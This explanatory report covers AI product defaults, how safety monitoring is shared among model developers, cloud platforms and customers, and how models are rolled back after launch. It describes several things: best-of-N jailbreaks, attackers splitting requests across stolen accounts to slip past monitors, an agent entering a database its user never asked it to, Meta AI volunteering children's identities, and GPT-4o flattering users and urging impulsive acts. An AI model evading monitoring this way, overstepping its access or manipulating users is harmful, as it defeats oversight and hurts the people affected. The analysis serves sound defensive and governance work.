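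Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented, and research on nudges has a poor reputation. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of studies and found no remaining evidence that nudges in general work. But their analysis pooled many techniques, and defaults do better than most. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that any missing studies probably had larger effects, but they advised caution about their tests for this. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates a similar effect for defaults, 0.58 standard deviations against Jachimowicz and colleagues' 0.68, but from only 14 observations and with a 95% range from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults very probably matter, but the size of their effect is too uncertain to plan a launch around exactly 27 points.

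A default may have a larger effect in an AI product than in a typical experiment on defaults. Participants in an experiment see the choice, for example as a box on a form, but many users of an AI product never see the setting.

### The Firefox switch

After users reacted angrily to its plans for AI, Mozilla added a control to its Firefox browser for turning off some or all AI features. In the following months, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features, according to Mozilla's chief executive (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*).

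Perhaps the other users were content. Many liked the translation feature, and Mozilla describes its AI features as optional, so someone who ignores them gains little by switching them off. Others may have disliked the features, but not enough to look through a menu, and some may not have known the switch existed. If only 5% of users knew about it, a fifth of those who knew turned everything off. Even that fraction would overstate how common dislike was among all users, because people who want a switch are the most likely to find it.

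Enzor-DeMeo warns against taking the figures as a sign that people love AI, citing a Pew survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But people who distrust AI companies can still be happy with a particular AI feature, such as a translation button.

Mozilla could test these explanations by randomly dividing users into three groups. It could show the first a notice about the switch, ask the second directly whether they want AI features, and leave the third alone. If the notice alone led many more people to turn AI off, not knowing about the switch was a large part of the explanation. If only the direct question did, the explanation was mostly inertia. If neither made much difference, most users probably accept the features.

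A switch that 1% of people use can still be worth building. In a product with 100 million users, that is a million people, some of whom may have strong reasons to use it, such as a duty of confidentiality to clients.

### Opt-in, opt-out or a question

A developer can also force a choice by requiring the user to answer, with neither option selected in advance. Jachimowicz and colleagues left such designs out of their comparison, so we can't tell from their 27-point figure how a forced choice would compare with either default. The table gives the best argument for each approach to the main settings.

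| Setting | For opt-in | For opt-out | For a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant appears | People opened the app for something else | People who would benefit may never find it | One question at installation settles it |
| What data it can read | A malicious email can reach less | The assistant is far more useful with access to files | Users can pick folders or apps when a task first needs them |
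| Whether chats train models | Users can't easily withdraw a chat after training | Developers get a broader sample, including for safety tests | The developer gets a real answer about something private |
| Whether it remembers | People share devices and forget what they have told it | Users needn't repeat themselves | The assistant can ask when it first has something to save |
| Whether it may act unasked | A mistake can cost money or destroy files | Users get help they wouldn't have thought to request | Users can allow reminders but refuse purchases |
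| What minors get | Adult features stay off until a parent or an age check allows them | Older teenagers keep useful features without asking anyone | A parent can decide, if the account is linked to one |

Forced choices work best when they are rare. If every new feature interrupts users with a question, they will start clicking without reading, as they do with approval prompts for coding agents. The wording can also steer their answers. "Help improve ChatGPT for everyone?" and "May OpenAI train on your private chats?" could describe the same setting and get quite different answers.

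A sensible way to choose a default is to consider what would happen to someone who didn't notice the setting for a year. They would lose very little if an assistant sat unused in a toolbar, so opt-out is easy to defend there. But they might lose a lot if it had been spending their money, so the ability to act unasked should be off by default, with separate permissions for different kinds of action. Letting an assistant read data deserves more caution than it usually gets, because of the risk of prompt injection.

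Training on chats is the hardest case. OpenAI's forecasts of how a new model will misbehave use conversations from people who allow training, so an opt-in rule could weaken a safety test. OpenAI would have plenty of conversations even if only 1% of users opted in, but those users might rarely discuss illness, debt or crime, and the forecasts would miss failures on those subjects. Requiring every user to choose yes or no would probably produce a broader sample than opt-in while still getting people's agreement.

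For minors, the protective setting should be the default, since a child who would be harmed by a feature is badly placed to judge it. But age estimates are sometimes wrong. If a system wrongly classed 1% of a billion adults as teenagers, ten million people would have to prove their age to get the ordinary product back. Those adults would be inconvenienced but could correct the error, whereas a teenager wrongly classed as an adult has no reason to report it.

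### Current settings in ChatGPT and Google Workspace

OpenAI uses conversations on personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists Free, Plus and Pro among the plans where this applies, and gives the opt-out setting as "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls. For ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API that programmers use, OpenAI doesn't train on any data unless the organisation opts in. Organisations, which often have someone to read the terms, therefore start with a more private setting than individuals do.

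OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out of training covers only new conversations. If a user rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after opting out, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate control for training on a user's full working environment. A parent can manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, but no one can do this for a teenager without a linked parent.

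In September 2026 some users of the forum Hacker News complained that they had turned off training on their ChatGPT chats and later found it on again. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an anonymous blog post, adds that other users, notably in the EU, had seen no change for months or years. OpenAI said it respects opt-outs but didn't explain the reports. Nobody has established whether the cause was a software fault, a change of account or users misremembering their settings. OpenAI could settle most such disputes by showing users when the setting last changed and what changed it.

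Memory has its own controls, in a different part of the settings menu. In June 2025, OpenAI gave free users a fuller form of memory. In most countries, those who already had memory on got it automatically, but users in Europe had to accept it first. A temporary chat is not saved to memory or used for training, but OpenAI tells users to choose it before the conversation begins, and someone whose conversation turns to a private matter partway through will probably not have done so.

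Google added Gemini to its Workspace business plans in January 2025 and raised the prices, so many organisations received an assistant they had not ordered. Administrators can turn it off for everyone or for particular groups. Google promises not to use Workspace customers' content to train models outside their own organisation without permission. A separate "smart features" setting, which lets Gmail and other apps use a person's messages and files, is off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default in most other places.

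### Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has since added Anthropic's. Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under its contract terms. It then chose different default settings for different places.

| Customers | Main setting for Anthropic's models | Separate setting for Copilot in Office apps |
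|---|---|---|
| Most businesses outside Europe | On | Not needed |
| EU, EFTA and UK | Off | On for organisations created after March 25, 2026; older ones must check their notices |
| Government clouds | No setting, because the models are unavailable | None |

Microsoft makes the European exception because Anthropic's models fall outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. The models are unavailable in US government clouds because they lack the required security certification. Neither reason concerns how well the models behave, so a French and a Canadian company could face the same risk of a wrong answer from Claude yet start with opposite settings.

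The separate setting then undid part of the European exception. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft told European administrators that Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint would start using Anthropic's models on May 4, 2026, unless they changed the setting. The models would process data outside the boundary, but Microsoft would store no customer data there. An administrator in Munich who had checked in January that the main setting was off could therefore have found Copilot using Claude on the company's spreadsheets in May.

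The default for Word is even less clear. In the May notice, Microsoft promised to add Word to this setting in the summer, but its *MC1296489*, a notice about editing Word documents, lists Anthropic's models as off in Europe until an administrator enables them. The two notices may concern different settings, so administrators are safer checking their own settings than relying on either notice.

### Features that arrive before the review

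Microsoft showed administrators the main Anthropic setting on December 8, 2025 and put it into effect on January 7, 2026. That gave them 30 days, including Christmas. An organisation that started a six-week privacy review on December 8 would have finished on January 19, 12 days after its staff could first use the models. A small firm with no specialist administrator might not have held a review at all.

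Gradual rollouts make this harder to manage. Microsoft introduced the change to different organisations at different times, so an administrator could look for a new feature, find nothing and see it appear a few weeks later. Permissions can also cause delays, because only a "global administrator" can change the main setting, and large organisations usually give this role, the most powerful one, to very few people.

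The cautious approach is to turn a new feature off when the notice arrives and turn it on after the review. Microsoft warns that some features may stop working without Anthropic's models. Staff who lose a tool they like may also paste a company contract into a personal ChatGPT account, where training is on by default and the employer has no controls. A long review can therefore increase the risk it is supposed to reduce, unless the organisation gives staff an approved alternative in the meantime.

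Vendors could remove much of the problem with one master setting that keeps every new AI feature off until an administrator approves it. New features would get somewhat less early use, and organisations that never read their notices would miss useful improvements. But each organisation could choose whether to use the setting, so a hospital could hold new features for approval without delaying them for a business that wants them immediately.

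### The price of Copilot

Home users have no administrator, and Microsoft also raised their subscription price when it added Copilot. The change reached Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans between October 2024 and January 2025, with the higher price applying at renewal. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over how it had explained the change to about 2.7 million customers.

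The annual price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan. Customers could keep their old plan without Copilot, now called "Classic", at the old price. But the ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that two emails and a blog post did not mention this option, and that subscribers saw it only after they had begun to cancel. If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed at the higher prices, together they paid between 108 and 135 million dollars a year more than they would have on Classic.

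Microsoft admits that the emails and the post didn't mention Classic. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the law firm Maddocks, Microsoft argues that subscribers expect software to keep changing, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were leaving. It also points to later posts, from January 2025, that did mention the plan. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle with these arguments, because a message that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by omitting the cheapest one. As of July 2026, the court had not given its judgment.

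The same month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation, which concerns the marketing rather than the assistant itself. An annual Personal plan there costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft gave subscribers a switch to disable Copilot in January 2025, but using it doesn't lower the price.

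### Meta AI in WhatsApp and Gemini on phones

Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened a case that July on the grounds that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on users of a dominant messaging app. Meta then changed its terms, which shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, and the authority expanded the case. In December, it ordered Meta to suspend those terms (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). The authority closed its case on June 8, 2026 because the European Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, 2026).

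A day later the Commission ordered Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp again. Meta had by then offered access for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to survive. Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and that Meta risks fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free.

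In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta limited Google's distribution deals in September 2025, after finding that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, but it may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini or make it the default. In December Mehta limited default deals to one year at a time, so that rivals get regular chances to bid. Both Google and the government appealed in early 2026.

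### Deception, competition and safety

These cases all concern an assistant bundled with another product, but they would fix different problems. If the ACCC wins, Australians may get refunds and Microsoft will have to describe its plans more clearly. Copilot itself would stay the same, including any tendency to give wrong answers or leak email. If the Commission wins, WhatsApp users will have more assistants to choose from. They won't necessarily be able to remove Meta's, and each additional chatbot means another company receives people's messages.

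Safety can also serve as an excuse for shutting out competitors. Meta argued that technical pressures justified excluding rival AI assistants, but the European Commission rejected that argument, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A platform that excludes rivals on safety grounds should have to show that its own assistant passes the same tests.

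A case from September 2026 shows a problem that competition and consumer law don't address. Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself singing in a car with one of her young daughters. Without being asked, Meta AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" When she selected it, the assistant named both her daughters, and further suggestions led to their ages. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the assistant seemed to have combined posts going back years, many by grandparents and other relatives.

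To prevent a case like Robins's, Meta would have to stop its assistant from identifying children for anyone, whatever the user's settings. An off switch on her own account might not have protected the children if strangers watching the video could still ask the assistant the same question. Clear pricing or a choice of rival chatbots wouldn't have helped her.

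## Dividing safety work between developers, cloud platforms and product partners

In the Robins case, Meta made the model, the assistant and the apps, so it could fix the fault by itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a model, another runs it in its cloud and a third builds it into a product. If someone misuses an insurer's chatbot, the insurer may know the person's name and the cloud platform may have the conversation. The developer knows most about how people abuse its model, but it may not have the name or the conversation.

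### Misuse spread over many requests

A classifier that sees one request at a time misses attacks whose steps look harmless separately. In an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Jailbreaks can also depend on repetition. In a "best-of-N" attack, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through.

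Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as common from attackers as from honest users. One such request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's to about 1 in 50,000, which is far too low to act on. Twenty of them, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by about a million, to roughly ten to one. The true odds would be lower because the requests aren't independent: a company's own security team also sends them in long runs. But a system that discards each request after answering it can't combine the evidence.

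Zero data retention therefore protects attackers as well as honest customers.

### One request, four routes

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks Claude Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in a login page. If the insurer buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic does all the safety work. Its classifiers check the request, and it stores the prompt and reply for 30 days while automated systems look for patterns. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The same applies to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs.

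AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs Bedrock models in accounts that developers can't access. The classifiers still check the request, but AWS stores the conversation, and how much it keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what a classifier flags. The programmer's question could therefore leave a record if it went to Claude but none if it went to GPT.

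Anthropic promises in its instructions that stored data, including conversations, stays inside Amazon's and Google's clouds, but it makes no such promise for Microsoft Foundry. A Foundry customer that has zero data retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use the model.

| Route | Who stores the conversation | Who reviews it | Who can close the customer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
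| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google | Automated systems inside Google's cloud | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's instructions don't say | Anthropic, under its general rules for these models | Microsoft |

These are the default arrangements. On every route, the company in the last column can cut off the insurer but usually can't identify the programmer. If the insurer runs a public chatbot, closing its account over one abusive user would also cut off all the chatbot's other users. OpenAI lets customers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that it can block one person without affecting the others. It also makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

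### The 30-day rule

Before June 2026, Bedrock stored no prompts or replies. It used automated classifiers to look for abuse, and AWS might share anonymised statistics from those classifiers with developers, but never the conversations.

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It now calls such models Covered Models, meaning that their abilities create enough risk to need extra safeguards, and it requires at least 30 days' data storage on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were added on November 9. Customers could keep their existing terms for older models. Nothing changed for people with personal Claude accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

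Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to send their prompts and the model's replies to Anthropic for storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) found that the model's list of permitted settings had only one entry. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", but an early version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* told Bedrock customers that stored data stays in AWS. Customers who read both pages couldn't have told whether their data would stay in AWS. Either the two companies disagreed or the arrangement had already changed when Anthropic wrote its page.

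Many organisations had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data away from model developers. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that without this protection, Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

Microsoft was both a seller and a customer of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) began offering the model in the GitHub Copilot coding assistant on launch day, and told business customers that it was off by default and required data retention. Microsoft then stopped its own employees from using Fable 5 in their internal version of GitHub Copilot. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft's legal and compliance teams were reviewing how Anthropic handles data. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft kept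 selling the model through GitHub Copilot and Foundry, and that Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years.

This is less hypocritical than it sounds, because each customer could make the same decision for itself. But Microsoft has far more lawyers than most of its customers, so if it needed time to study the terms, a small firm probably needed more.

AWS took over the review at some point after the launch. It now describes a setting under which its own staff may review conversations inside its boundary without sharing them with the developer. AWS's *Data retention* calls the June setting "legacy". The change ended Anthropic's direct view of Bedrock customers' conversations and restored much of the separation those customers had lost.

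In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. It still called storage essential for catching attacks that span many requests. A week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for such attacks while keeping zero data retention.

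### Storage in the customer's cloud

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read anything. Customers pay their cloud provider for storage, but Anthropic charges nothing extra.

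Anthropic developed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Many of these customers must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to do any human review.

The scheme wasn't ready in September, so in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The real-time classifiers and Anthropic's usage policy still applied. But some large companies were using Anthropic's most capable public models without the cross-request monitoring that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Limiting the exception to internal use was sensible, because a company knows its own staff much better than it knows the people who use its public chatbot.

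OpenAI's equivalent is called Private Safety Processing. The company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI's staff learn only what type of activity an alert concerns and how severe it is, while the customer gets the full alert. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, says that when a classifier flags an exchange or the system samples it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's own storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days.

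| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the automated system examines | A rolling window of traffic | Related exchanges that a classifier flags or the system samples |
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's storage, or in another version OpenAI's, encrypted |
| Who receives the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff receive | No conversation content | The alert's category and severity, with no conversation content |

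Both systems are now in use. OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22, according to Convective, and its documentation lists the system as an option for customers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported on November 25 that Anthropic's scheme had entered public beta on Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, with Foundry to follow. Amazon and Google run the checks on Bedrock and Google Cloud, so Anthropic depends on them to run its safeguards properly.

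OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models, by written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then store and read that customer's flagged conversations. This clause matters to the customer's lawyers and to anyone relying on OpenAI to catch attackers, because the customers OpenAI suspects most can lose zero retention.

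### When customers review their own alerts

A customer can often judge an alert better than the developer can. The insurer's security team knows whether the programmer had permission to test the login page, or can ask. If a criminal has stolen an employee's password, the insurer is the victim and has a strong reason to act quickly. Alerts can also concern the agent itself. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database that its user never asked it to enter.

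Reviewing alerts takes staff, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If a bank has two million sessions a month and the system flags one in 2,000, the bank gets 1,000 alerts. At 15 minutes each, they take 250 hours a month to review, or about one and a half full-time analysts. Anthropic's alerts contain neither prompts nor replies, so the analyst must also find the conversation in the bank's storage. A bank can afford these analysts, but a small software company may leave alerts unreviewed.

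Sending the alert to the customer achieves little if the customer is the attacker. This has already been a problem, as the virus researchers in Anthropic's September threat report kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Requiring customers to qualify for the scheme will exclude many front companies, but it won't stop a dishonest manager who also receives the alerts. OpenAI's staff would at least see repeated severe alerts from one customer, while Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any such signal to Anthropic's staff.

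Attackers can also spread their work across customers. If the attacker in the earlier example splits the twenty requests equally among accounts stolen from four companies, each company sees five. Five requests multiply the odds of an attacker by only 32, to about 1 in 3,100. Nobody would investigate that, although all twenty requests together would show that an attack was very likely. A developer or cloud platform can find such patterns only if its automated systems compare customers with one another. Customers that want their data kept separate may object to that.

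The developer also learns less. Anthropic's investigators could write its threat reports because they could read what scammers and hackers had typed. They can't read the conversations under the new scheme, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use them to train its classifiers either. If a classifier wrongly flags thousands of legitimate security tests, the developer may find out only when customers complain.

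Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. He thinks the technology is feasible but hard to verify. In August, outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's privacy claims because the company had not yet published the technical details (The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). It has since published a white paper. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

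Customers could test whether the monitoring works by staging an attack. With the developer's agreement, a company's security team could spread a fake break-in over 20 sessions and several accounts, repeat this with different methods, and count how many produce an alert. If the system catches 18 of 20 attacks, the company can reasonably rely on it for that kind of attack. If it catches three, the company is getting very little protection for its storage costs and extra work. Developers could combine these results from many customers without seeing any real conversations.

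### The Bing test in India

Companies can also fail to share safety work before a launch. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the newspaper published the denial, Microsoft confirmed that small tests had included an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

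Few people may have used that version, and the reports of odd behaviour don't establish that anyone was harmed. But the case shows that a review board can do little if it has to wait for a partner to submit its plans. Microsoft already had the model and the users, so it was able to go ahead without approval. A developer can make approval harder to skip by keeping a key that the partner needs to serve a new model to the public. The partner would then have to ask before the test, and its engineers couldn't miss the step through haste or confusion.

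### What EU law requires of each company

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does, regardless of the role named in its contracts. The table uses a recruitment tool as an example because the Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Anthropic | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what they need to know. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
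| Provider of an AI system | A software firm that puts Claude into a recruitment tool under its own name | For high-risk systems, manage risks, test the system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | An employer that uses the tool | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it, keep logs and report serious incidents |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Model providers' duties began in August 2025. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

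An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act without noticing, and take on the heavier duties of that role. The Act has no separate role for a cloud platform that only hosts another company's model. Amazon is a provider when it sells an assistant under its own name, but its monitoring for Anthropic on Bedrock is based mostly on their contract. Anthropic must report serious incidents to the EU, but it may depend on AWS or the customer to learn of those on Bedrock.

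The Act also complicates zero data retention. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, even if their AI supplier has agreed to store nothing. These logs record events and need not contain whole conversations, but storage that deletes its contents after 30 days is not enough on its own.

A new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

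The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to private property and the destruction of personal files. It does not cover a company's lost profits, and a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim. If an agent deleted someone's family photos, the owner might have a claim. A business whose contract prices leaked through an office assistant would need to rely on its contract or another law.

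Wrong answers are harder to classify. Under the directive, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, like a mistake in a book. The patient could reply that the software was defective because it produced dangerous advice. Courts haven't settled this, and their answer may determine how much the directive matters for chatbots.

When a model inside another company's product causes harm, the injured person may be able to sue both companies. The product's maker is liable for the whole product, and the developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. Their contract can divide the cost between them, but it can't reduce what the injured person may claim. As long as companies control the product, they also stay liable for defects they introduce through updates or fail to fix with a necessary safety update.

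Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove. But people have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and a log kept for only 30 days will usually have been deleted by the time they do. It is unclear how courts will treat a company that can't produce a conversation because it promised never to keep it.

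### What a partner contract must settle

A contract between a developer, a platform and a customer organisation should answer these questions before the model reaches any users:

- Who runs the real-time classifiers, and who may loosen them?
- Who stores conversations, where and for how long, and who holds the encryption keys?
- Who reads an alert, and how quickly? One working day is reasonable for a suspected attack, but a stolen password needs a response within hours.
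- Which confirmed cases must the customer report to the developer, and how much can it report without revealing confidential material?
- May automated systems compare activity across customers?
- Who can block one end user, and what identifier does the customer pass on to make that possible? Who hears the appeal?
- Which changes need the other company's approval (a new model, a new country, a younger audience), and what stops a launch that doesn't have it?
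- How often do the companies stage a fake attack to test the monitoring, and who sees the results?
- Who keeps the records that a regulator or court may ask for, and who reports a serious incident?
- Who pays if the product injures someone, and does that company have the money or insurance to do so?
- If a seller adds another company's model to its product, whose data terms apply, and how much notice does the customer get before they change?

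## Monitoring, rollback and recall after launch

When staff confirm that an alert is real, someone has to decide what happens to the model. A rollback replaces it with an earlier version, and a recall withdraws it from users altogether. Neither affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts methods that security teams use to respond to computer break-ins. It sorts a developer's options into five groups, which the developer can combine.

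| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Ban some accounts, or keep only an approved list | Attackers can steal an approved account |
| Limit usage | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Does little against harm that needs only one reply |
| Limit abilities | Filter dangerous replies, or stop the model from setting itself new tasks | Filters also block honest requests |
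| Limit uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, perhaps with earlier versions | Everyone loses it, including people who depend on it |

In one of their examples, a developer learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. In another, attackers are getting past a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping access for approved customers but shuts the model down for everyone, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

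### A plan to write before launch

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what will trigger a response, who may order it and what users will fall back to. A plan for a chatbot that can also act on its user's behalf might include these entries:

| What to measure | What triggers action | Who may act | What users fall back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies about suicide that break the developer's policy | Twice the rate before the last update | The safety lead on duty | The previous model |
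| Actions the user didn't authorise | One confirmed case of serious damage | Any engineer on duty | The same model, with approval for every action |
| Jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons | One that works on many kinds of request | The head of security | A weaker model for that subject |
| Flattery and pressure in ordinary chats | A clear rise in a weekly sample, or objections from several expert testers | The head of the product | The previous model |

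Raising the level that triggers an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. Suppose a service normally gets an average of ten independent reports a day of some kind of bad reply, and staff set an alarm to go off at 20 reports in a day. Chance alone would set it off about once every nine and a half months. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would go off after about two days on average. But a developer that watched 100 measures this way would get a false alarm about every three days, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Setting every alarm at 25 would cut the total to about one false alarm every seven months, but a doubling would then take about six days to detect.

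Some responses have to be automatic. A filter that blocks instructions for a weapon can't wait for a manager's approval, because the harm is done once the user has read them. For other responses, O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. They also describe the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which a company or its safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed the decision to restart. AI developers could likewise make it easier to pause a service than to restart it. Many people should be able to order a pause, since a mistaken one may only interrupt service for a few hours, while restarting should require evidence that the fault is gone.

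Outsiders know little about developers' actual plans. The standards group Guidelight graded five developers on what they had published about containing a model that acts against its own maker. *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, a short news brief by Scott, reports that OpenAI did best, with a score of three out of five, and Anthropic and Meta did worst. A company may keep a good plan private, partly because breaking a specific promise could count as deceptive marketing, but a hospital choosing a model can't rely on a plan it hasn't seen.

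### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people. More dangerously, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday were sure that something was wrong. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so most of them had probably used the faulty version.

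OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests a model had to pass measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch harm to ordinary users, such as an enthusiastic yes to someone who asks whether to quit their job.

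OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it. Their approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people tend to like being flattered. If 53% of users prefer the more flattering of two replies, a trial ten times larger will only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

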